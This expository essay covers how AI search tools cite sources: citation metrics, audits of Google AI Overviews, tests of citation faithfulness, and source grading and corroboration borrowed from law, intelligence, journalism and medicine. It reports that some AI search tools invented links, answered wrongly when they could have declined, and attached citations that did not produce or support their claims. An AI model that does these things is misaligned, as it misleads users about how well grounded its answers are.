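To score a whole answer, researchers often use two ratios, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied to AI search tools:

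citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Citation precision and recall can differ a lot. In 2023, Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5 percent, meaning that most of its links supported the statements they were attached to. Its recall was only 58.7 percent, so many of its statements lacked full support.

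Suppose that the assistant gives the resident a longer answer with ten claims and a list of four pages. Six claims have a link to a page that supports them. Two have a link to a page that does not support them, although another page in the list does. Two have no link, and none of the four pages supports them. An auditor could then report any of three figures:

- 6 of 8, or 75 percent, of the cited claims have support
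- 6 of 10, or 60 percent, of all claims have support
- 8 of 10, or 80 percent, of all claims have support if any listed page counts

With one link per claim, the 75 percent is also the citation precision, and the 60 percent is the citation recall. A resident who clicks on a link will find the claim there three times out of four, but can check only 60 percent of the answer this way. The 80 percent measures how closely the answer follows the displayed pages. This is a fair measure of whether the assistant makes things up, but a reader would have to search all four pages to check each claim.

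Each figure can also rise without any improvement in the answer. If the assistant deletes the two bad links, support among cited claims rises from 75 to 100 percent, but the resident can only check the same claims as before. If it attaches all four pages to every claim, recall rises from 60 to 80 percent, but precision falls to 8 good links out of 40 if each of the eight supportable claims has only one page that supports it. Auditors can catch both tricks by reporting recall and precision together.

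Auditors also have to decide whether to score individual claims, whole answers or both. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, did both with SourceCheckup, which they ran on seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not fully support about 30 percent of individual statements and nearly half of whole responses. In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the automated grader agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88 percent of the time.

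The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a more basic skill, identifying the source of a given text, so its results are not comparable with support rates. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, since a standard Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools often answered wrongly instead of declining, invented some links, and sometimes cited copies of the article on other sites. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers did not guarantee correct citations.

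### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above the search results, with links to web pages. Google says they reach more than two billion people. Two audits from 2026 seem to conflict. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found 11.0 percent of claims unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of cited statements about health, leaving 43.3 percent unsupported.

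| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 55,393 trending US searches, half of them about sports | 3,611 health questions with a median length of 31 words |
| Dates | March 13 to April 21, 2026 | September 16 to 18, 2026 |
| Unit | 98,020 atomic claims | 12,175 cited statements, each a paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that count | Every page the overview cites | Only the pages attached to the statement |
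| Claims without a citation | Included | Reported separately |
| Grader | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a general-purpose model | HallOumi, a small model built to check claims against documents |
| Agreement with people | 98 of 100 verdicts | 81 of 100 verdicts |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split each overview into atomic claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0 percent of all claims, appeared on none of the cited pages. One such claim was that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS. For another 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described it looping around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4 percent,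 the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The 11.0 percent rate of unsupported claims may be too high. The crawler could not read posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which overviews often cite, so claims that depended on those posts counted as unsupported. If the posts supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages had also changed before the crawler read them, which made correct forecasts look wrong. But the rate could also be too low, because people checked only 20 of the grader's verdicts for each label. The grader labeled support as "clear" for 85 percent of all claims, and 20 verdicts can't rule out an error rate of several percent among them.

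Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. They counted a statement as supported only if its own citations supported at least half of its factual sentences. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it. Factual statements with no citation made up 20.8 percent of everything in the overviews.

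HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 51 of the 67 that human coders accepted (a sensitivity of 0.761), and rejected 30 of the 33 that they rejected (a specificity of 0.909). Agnoli and colleagues used these figures to correct the raw support rate:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. If uncited factual statements, like the two unlinked claims in the bridge example, counted as failures, the corrected rate would drop to about 40 percent.

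Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the gap between the audits comes from their harder questions and the different grader. The questions probably explain only a small part. In their data, raw support fell from 52.2 percent for the least complex questions to 46.3 percent for the most complex, and was 49.9 percent for short questions. Health as a topic does not explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found their highest support there, at 94.8 percent, although from only 74 overviews. The strict grader accounts for around ten percentage points, if the correction is right.

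The remaining difference is more than 30 points, and much of it may come from which pages count as support for a claim. In the example of ten claims, changing which pages count raised support from 60 to 80 percent of all claims. The effect could be larger for an overview that cites eight pages, since a claim with the wrong link has seven other pages that might support it. Nobody has scored the same overviews both ways, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from misplaced links. Google may also have changed the system between April and September.

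Checkers of medical journal articles look only at the reference attached to a claim. If reference 7 doesn't support a sentence, they record an error even if reference 12 would have supported it. The journals should therefore be compared with the 43.3 percent for AI Overviews, rather than with the 11.0 percent, which is close to the journals' 8.0 percent of major errors. Even the low end of the confidence interval for the 43.3 percent, about 31 percent, is well above the journals' total of 16.9 percent.

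The results also depend on whether one counts claims or answers. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 89 percent of claims had support, but only 41.9 percent of overviews had support for all of their claims, so most overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues confuse the two measures when they describe earlier research. They write that a 2025 evaluation found between 50 and 90 percent of "response statements" without full support, but the range appears to be the one from SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues reported for whole responses.

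Agnoli and colleagues then asked whether well-supported overviews were also more accurate. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' criteria, and the overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and support was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations did about as well on accuracy and completeness combined (40.4 percent) as those with citations (39.2 percent).

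This does not show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one, because nobody graded individual statements for truth. The accuracy score mostly reflects omissions, since 89 percent of the lost points were for missing content and 11 percent for errors. Each overview's support rate was also a rough measurement, based on about four statements and an imperfect grader, which would hide a modest relationship. A weak one did appear among short questions, where the correlation between support and the combined score was 0.06. Still, a patient can't infer from an overview's good citations that its advice would satisfy a physician.

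### Whether the source produced the claim

Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing relationship. The web pages may be outdated or may depart from medical consensus. The model may answer mainly from its training, so that the pages make little difference. Or it may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The last two explanations would make the citations unfaithful. They could not determine which explanation was correct.

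Some systems write an answer and its citations together, while others add citations to a finished answer. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) also describes systems that first select passages and then write only what those passages support. This ties the text closely to its evidence but requires running the model several times. A citation added to a finished answer can fully support a claim, but it played no part in producing that claim.

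Some professions accept citing a source that the writer found after settling on the claim. A lawyer who is already convinced of a point looks for a case that supports it, and the judge cares only whether the case supports it. A scientist may write a familiar fact from memory and then look up a reference. Intelligence analysts have a stronger reason to cite what they used. If an agency learns that an informant made up a report, it needs to know which of its judgments relied on that report, and if analysts had added endnotes for appearance, it would identify the wrong ones. An AI company would need the same record of sources used if it wanted to find the answers affected by a newspaper's mistake.

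A citation may fail to support an answer because the answer is wrong. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure, where the answer is wrong, from citation failure, where the answer is right but the citations don't fully support it. Suppose a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", changing the citations can't fix the error. If it gives the right date but cites only the document about the coup, the reader can't confirm that Kinshasa is the capital. An audit that scores both cases as "unsupported" doesn't show developers whether to improve the answers or the citations.

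Buchmann and Gurevych measured citation failure alone by giving 18 models questions with known answers and known evidence, and scoring the citations only where the answer was correct. When a single document contained the evidence, nearly all models with more than three billion parameters cited it almost every time. Models did worse on questions that required a chain of two to four facts. The best model, GPT-5.2, cited on average 87 percent of the necessary documents, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 54 percent. Models usually cited the document that contained the final answer but tended to omit the documents for earlier steps, which a reader would notice only by trying to retrace the reasoning.

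These scores concern support, not faithfulness. The benchmark expects a model to cite the right document even if it already knew the answer from training. One way to test faithfulness is to remove a document d from the model's input and see how far the probability of the claim falls:

contribution of d = ln P(claim | all documents) − ln P(claim | all documents except d)

If the probability of "two girders" is 0.9 with the inspectors' report and 0.3 without it, the report's contribution is ln(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. But if the input also includes the newspaper story that repeats the figure, removing the report might lower the probability only to 0.88, a contribution of about 0.02. The model may still have relied on the report, since the story supplies the same figure when the report is removed. The test is therefore least informative when several pages repeat the same fact, which is common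 on the web.

Researchers can also examine the computation itself. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and told it to add a citation only if the document it was given contained relevant information. Each question ran twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and watched whether the model became more or less inclined to begin a citation. They scored each swap as

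(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term measures how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop, which ends the sentence. If the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and +1 after the swap, the score is 3/6, so the swap restored half of the citing behavior.

Many parts of the model contributed to citation, and none controlled it alone. Disrupting one part often prevented a citation, but restoring one rarely produced it. An important early step was matching names that occurred in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda". Changing the model's internal activity at that word in the question could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both runs. Activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences, although Van Dort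 and Heuss had expected it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

They also restored more than 90 percent of missing citations by making the components they had found 1.2 times as strong, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. These results fit their suggestion that the decision to cite is made alongside the answer rather than following from it. Such a model could cite the inspectors' report because the bridge's name appears in it, whether or not the model got the number of girders there.

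The evidence for this is still limited. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that the answer and the citation depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently.

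## Judging the source: first-hand knowledge, hearsay and reliability grades

Even when a citation supports its claim and the model actually used it, the claim is only as reliable as the source. In the bridge example, all four documents say that two girders are cracked, but only the inspectors looked at the girders. The reporter read what the inspectors wrote, and the people behind the two websites read what the reporter wrote, so each step added a chance of misreading without adding a new observation of the bridge.

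All four professions judge a source's quality by its closeness to the facts, its track record and its interests. They give more weight to sources that are closer to the facts.

### Personal knowledge and hearsay

Courts apply the idea most strictly. *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows witnesses to testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to find that they have personal knowledge of it. That evidence can be their own testimony. In the injured driver's suit against the town, the inspectors could testify to the cracks they saw, but the reporter could not, because she never went under the bridge. The rule exempts expert witnesses, so an engineer could give an opinion based on facts other people observed.

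The reporter might offer to tell the jury what the inspectors said. The drafters' note to *Rule 602* explains that the rule would still prevent the reporter from testifying to the subject matter of their statement. The rule against hearsay determines whether the jury may hear the statement itself.

Hearsay is a statement that a person made somewhere other than on the witness stand in the current trial, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does with the intention of asserting something. Suppose a resident wrote to the town in January, "Your bridge is cracked." The letter is hearsay if the driver's lawyer offers it to prove that the bridge was cracked. It is not hearsay if the lawyer offers it only to prove that the town had received a warning, because the town received the warning even if the resident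 was mistaken.

The drafters' notes in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) base the hearsay rule on the ways testimony can go wrong. A jury must evaluate a witness's perception, memory and narration. An inspector may have mistaken a scratch for a crack, forgotten which girder it was in, or written only "two" when reporting two cracks. Some writers add sincerity as a fourth factor. Ideally, witnesses therefore testify under oath, in front of the jury and subject to cross-examination. The notes treat cross-examination as the main safeguard today. Someone whose words reach the court secondhand may have spoken under none of these conditions.

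The drafters wrote that some hearsay may be better than much live testimony, and they considered letting judges weigh each item on its merits. They rejected that approach because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. Instead, they kept a general ban with exceptions for whole classes of statements. Anyone who writes source rules for an AI system has a similar choice between case-by-case judgment and fixed classes. Fixed classes are easier to score, but they will sometimes exclude good sources and admit bad ones.

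### What can stand in for a live witness

One exception to the hearsay rule allows a statement made while the speaker is perceiving the event it describes, or immediately afterwards. If a cyclist texts a friend, "I'm under the bridge and there's a crack in the girder," the cyclist has had no time to forget and little time to invent anything. But the cyclist may still have mistaken a line of rust for a crack. Courts have also hesitated to accept such a statement on its own when nobody can identify the speaker.

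The inspectors' report would need a different exception, which covers records. An organization's record is admissible if it comes from someone with knowledge, was made around the time of the event, and is of a kind the organization regularly keeps. Courts rely on systematic checking, habit and a duty to be accurate instead of a live witness. A similar exception for public offices covers what officials observed under a legal duty to report and, in civil cases, the factual findings of an authorized investigation. Judges can still exclude a record if its source or circumstances suggest it is untrustworthy.

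These safeguards have to extend to everyone who supplied the information. Most courts have excluded a bystander's account recorded in a police report, because the officer has a duty to be accurate but the bystander does not. If the inspectors' report repeats an angler's remark that the crack appeared in January, the report is good evidence of the crack but poor evidence of the date. The motive for making a record can matter too. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railroad engineer's accident report, offered by the railroad's side, because its purpose was litigation and not running trains.

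AI output fits badly into this scheme. Under the rules only a person can make a statement, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Its latest draft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Courts would then rely on a reliable process instead of a first-hand witness, as they rely on routine record-keeping for a business record.

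### Letters, numbers and descriptions

Intelligence analysts can rarely question a source in front of the reader, so they grade it. The best-known scheme is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence introduced around the start of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. Each report gets a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
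|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The worst reliability grade is E, for someone with a bad record. A new informant gets an F because there is no record to go on.

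Probability theory gives a reason to keep the two grades apart. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The fraction depends on the source, and the prior odds depend on what else the analyst knows. Suppose a source is nine times as likely to report cracks when a bridge has them as when it doesn't. If the bridge has just closed and the analyst puts the odds of cracks at 1 to 1, the report raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the bridge is new and the analyst puts the odds at 1 to 99, the same report raises them to 9 to 99, or about 8 percent.

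In practice, people struggle to assign the letter and number grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined ratings from a US Army field exercise in 1968 and found that most were matching pairs such as B2 or C3. In 1975, Michael Samet asked army officers to translate the grades into probabilities. Their interpretations varied widely, and the number influenced them more than the letter.

David Mandel and colleagues ran two more experiments, published in 2023, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. Each analyst saw every combination of letter and number and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The more the letter and number diverged, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when rating the same combination again. This undermines the case for a two-part code, because the second grade adds the most when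 it differs from the first, as in A5 or E1.

American analysts who write for policymakers describe their sources in words. ODNI's Directive 206 calls these descriptions source descriptors, and Directive 203 lists what they can cover, including the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. A descriptor for the bridge might be "a March inspection report by engineers who examined the girders and who work for the town". The reader can learn from this that the source is first-hand and that the engineers' employer has an interest in the matter, but couldn't learn either from "B2". But nobody can sort or average descriptors, and a developer who wanted to reward good ones would need a judge model to read them.

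### Anonymous officials and medical trials

Reporters write similar descriptions when they can't name a source. The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is information and not opinion, is vital to the story, is unavailable on the record, and comes from a reliable source in a position to have direct knowledge. The requirement of direct knowledge resembles Rule 602. An AP manager must also know who the source is and approve the material. The Society of Professional Journalists adds that reporters should consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. Readers see only a phrase such as "an official who has read the inspection report", and otherwise have to rely on the news agency's track record.

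Medicine puts much less weight on who is speaking. GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use, rates the certainty of the evidence about one outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished, or patients or treatments that differ from the ones in question ("indirectness"). They can raise it if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. Evidence from badly run trials with imprecise estimates can fall from high to low, however eminent the researchers.

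This procedure also helps graders agree. Reem Mustafa and colleagues reported in 2013 that when members of GRADE's own working group rated evidence by overall impression, the reliability of a pair of raters was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. When they followed GRADE's steps, it rose to 0.72. Among students, it rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

GRADE also shows that being closer to events doesn't always make a source more reliable. A doctor who watches a patient recover has first-hand knowledge of the recovery, but can't see whether the drug caused it. A statistician who compares two groups of patients without meeting any of them can judge that better.

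### What is first-hand for an AI system

An assistant's claim can come from a tool it ran, a document it retrieved or a memory from training. Of these, running a tool is the closest to first-hand observation. If the assistant asks the town's road-closure service about a bridge and receives "closed", it sees the reply directly, and the system's log can preserve the exchange. The reply can still be wrong, because the service may be out of date or the assistant may have asked about the wrong bridge.

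When the assistant retrieves a document, it is in the reporter's position under Rule 602, because it has read the words but has not seen the girders. It can report first-hand that the inspectors' report records two cracked girders, but not that two girders are cracked. For the same reason, it should prefer the inspectors' report to the newspaper story, which is one step further from the girders, and should not count the two copied stories as additional evidence.

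A memory from training is harder to trace to a source. Many texts shaped the model's parameters, and usually nobody can tell which of them, if any, led it to write "two". The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, a drafting memorandum for the hearsay rules, lists a question about human memory that also applies here, whether what is in the witness's mind is "actually something constructed since the event". In legal terms, the source resembles the unidentified bystander. It would get an F in the Admiralty code, although an analyst could still grade the information by comparing it with other evidence.

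Some such memories still have value as evidence. Under the hearsay rules, courts can accept a community's reputation as evidence of land boundaries and important historical events, because people with personal knowledge have probably spoken up and others have discussed what they said. A model's memory that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a similar basis, unlike its memory of a small-town bridge.

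Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how well models answer questions about recent news without searching. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had a model write five-option multiple-choice questions about details in that day's articles from six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions. Models answered 51 to 61 percent correctly without search and 89 to 97 percent with it. Guessing would give 20 percent, so models can often pick the right detail about an event they have no record of.

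In the bridge answer, the closest source differs from claim to claim. The closure service is the closest source for whether the bridge is shut now, and the inspectors' report is the closest for the number of girders. The closest source for the reason is the order from whichever official shut the bridge, but the assistant's four documents don't include it. The autumn reopening hasn't happened yet, so any source for it can only be a forecast.

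### When search finds the wrong page

The full test by Suzgun and colleagues covered six chatbots with their normal search tools. They answered 88.1 percent of the questions correctly on average, with scores ranging from 69.0 percent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Having answer options to choose from raised their scores. On questions from a separate day, accuracy was 86.9 percent with options and only about 71 percent without them.

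Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7 percent, it had found a source on the same topic that gave different details. Retrieval accounted for 71.5 percent of the errors, whereas misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3 percent. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between retrieval and misreading is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

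All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other services. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet, though it made up only 3.1 percent of the citations. One question was about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant crews. The share was 7 percent in the BBC Hindi article and 10 to 12 percent in the English sources the chatbots found. Both figures may be right for different dates or definitions, so a source with a good reputation can still be the wrong one for a particular claim.

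Chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 cited something in 97.8 percent of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third. Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31 (p = 0.54). A test of so few chatbots could easily have missed a real relationship, but developers can't assume there is one.

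Sometimes a chatbot can't use the closest source. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. Suzgun and colleagues point out that these chatbots may be complying with the restrictions rather than searching poorly.

### Sources that hide their interests

A source can be close to the facts and still have a reason to select or distort them. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that pose as local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, with rates ranging from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

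NewsGuard has an interest in this result, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The rate may also be higher than for election questions in general because of how NewsGuard chose the questions. But NPR, the American public radio network, found something similar in October. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT used a network of such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

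An earlier NPR test was more encouraging (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers. Four search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

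The two kinds of test measure different skills, which correspond roughly to the number and the letter in the Admiralty code. To reject the monastery story, a chatbot has to recognize that the information is false, and other pages can help with that. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76 percent of the others. The Beacon's stories could all be accurate. The problem is who published them and why, which fact-checking a single story would not reveal.

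Chatbots are also worse at noticing false premises that nobody has promoted. When Suzgun and colleagues added small factual errors to their questions, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent.

### Reputation or evidence

One remedy is to grade each outlet and have AI systems prefer the better ones. The benchmark NewsBench already includes a score for source quality. One objection is that this rewards reputation over evidence. Almost anyone would give the Associated Press a high grade, yet its report about missiles in Poland was false. Such a system might rank a national newspaper's summary above the inspectors' report published on a little-known municipal website. A new local paper would start with no grade, and might never build a readership if assistants didn't cite it. GRADE avoids much of this by assessing how researchers obtained a result.

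But a reader often has no direct evidence to examine. When a story relies on an unnamed official, the outlet's record is most of what the reader has, and it is relevant because it helps determine the fraction in Bayes' rule. The Beacon is a harder case for critics of outlet grades, because its bias shows only when someone looks at all 16 stories together. A system that judged each claim on its own evidence could pass all 16 stories.

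It seems reasonable, then, to use what is known about an outlet when the evidence for a claim is unavailable, and to give the outlet less weight when the evidence is available. The inspectors' report would then count for more than the newspaper, whatever their grades. The system would also do better to give the reason for a grade than the grade alone, as analysts do with source descriptors. "A site that has published only stories about this candidate" is more useful to a voter than a score of 40 out of 100.

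Models are not yet good at writing such descriptions. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, asked eight models for background checks on 200 news outlets, covering matters such as ownership, funding, bias and failed fact-checks. The models recovered only 24 to 30 percent of the facts in checks written by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Giving them nearly 22,000 web documents to search raised that figure by at most about three percentage points. The models were mostly small or old, and a model could lose points for omitting details that few readers need, so current systems may do better.

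Developers could instead have people write the descriptions and retrieve them along with the pages. That would work for established outlets, but partisan sites can appear faster than people can describe them. The operators of the Alaska Independent, a site covering that state's Senate race, registered its web address only five months before the election.

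## Counting independent sources

Anyone who can register one site like the Alaska Independent can register ten and run the same story on all of them. An assistant that only counted pages would find ten sources for the story. A second source corroborates a claim only if it did not get the claim from the first, so the nine extra sites would provide no corroboration.

A second source is valuable because it can expose the first one's mistakes. If inspectors miscounted the cracked girders in a bridge, a second team that examined the bridge itself would probably get a different number, while a website that copied the report would repeat the mistake. Sources can also share a mistake without copying, for example if both teams used the same faulty gauge. Two sources are independent if, once you know whether the event happened, learning what one reported doesn't help you predict what the other will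 report.

### Second sources in four professions

Journalism's two-source rule is best known from Watergate. Esther Enkin of the Canadian broadcaster CBC recalls that Washington Post reporters relied on an FBI official they could not name. Newsrooms apply the rule with varying strictness. Guidance for the BBC's website journalists made two independent sources the basic rule but usually accepted a BBC correspondent alone. It also told editors to avoid running a news agency's story that seemed to come from a local newspaper, unless they had confirmed the facts or got more quotes. In its *Standards & Values*, Reuters prefers two or more sources and forbids reporters to write "sources" when they have only one.

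Courts usually don't require a set number of sources. In an American trial, one witness is usually enough if the jury believes them. Treason is an exception, since the Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. Federal courts also want independent evidence to support a confession made outside court. With few exceptions, Scots criminal law requires evidence from at least two sources for the essential facts of a crime. If a witness told five friends the same story before the trial, the story still has only one source.

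Intelligence analysts look for sources that fail in different ways. All-source analysis combines informants' reports with intercepted messages, satellite images and public information. An informant may lie for money, and a satellite image can't show what is under a roof, but the two are unlikely to lead to the same wrong answer.

Scientists set the strictest standard, because replication requires another team to repeat the study with new data. Recalculating a result from the original data can reveal an arithmetic error, but not an unrepresentative sample. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. The effect was statistically significant in 97 percent of the original studies and 36 percent of the replications.

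### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it had mobile laboratories for making them. Their estimate cited multiple sources for the laboratories but relied almost entirely on one, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had supplied about 100 reports through a foreign intelligence service. That service refused to let the Americans question him. The Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which distributed the reports, did not try to check them because it considered itself only a conduit.

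Three other informants seemed to corroborate the story, with one report each. One was a known fabricator. The Pentagon's intelligence service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another withdrew his story in 2003, and the third also proved problematic. Because there seemed to be several sources, people were less inclined to check the main one, Curveball. When a CIA division chief heard from the foreign intelligence service that Curveball might be a fabricator, he didn't think it mattered much, because he assumed that other reporting supported the case.

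Satellite images contradicted Curveball by showing a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball picked out components in photographs that resembled the ones he had described. The CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a weapons program, although investigators later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Using Curveball's identification to support his own claim comes close to circular reporting, in which a claim returns by another route and looks like confirmation. The CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated in May 2004.

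American contractors had also tested the design. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, they carried out a "replication" of it, though it is unclear what kind, and found that it worked. This was evidence that someone could build such a laboratory, but not that Iraq had done so.

### What a second report is worth

Bayes' rule also gives the value of a second source. Each report multiplies the odds by the fraction in the rule, called the likelihood ratio.

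Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.2, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each source reports the event with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

- One report: 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5
- Two independent reports: 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

Now suppose that the second source copies the first with probability c, and otherwise investigates for itself. The joint likelihood ratio of two positive reports is

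(0.8 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.8]) / (0.2 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.2])

The brackets contain the probability that the second source reports the event, given that the first one did. If it copies half the time, c is 0.5 and the calculation runs:

- If the event happened: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- If it did not: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Joint likelihood ratio: 0.72 / 0.12 = 6
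- Odds: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6

The second report therefore raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the second source always copies, the joint ratio is 4 and the second report adds nothing.

In the bridge example, a reader who treated the newspaper story and the two websites as independent sources would multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by 4 three times, get odds of 16, and put the probability of two cracked girders at 0.94. But all three pages took the figure from the inspectors' report, directly or through the newspaper, so the correct ratio for the three together is 4, and the probability is 0.5. Adding the inspectors' report itself doesn't change that. If the town deleted the report, the copies would be useful, but only as evidence of what it had contained. If the reporter had asked the inspectors to recheck their count before publishing, the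 story would add some evidence of its own.

### Several links, one origin

AI assistants often cite copies of one source as if they were independent sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic correctness check, but 33.2 percent cited several web addresses that led back to the same origin. Checking only whether each link supports its sentence would not catch this problem.

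Copied articles are common on the web. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and missed many matching articles. They classified 150 matched pairs and found that the most common causes were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and shared ownership (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices.

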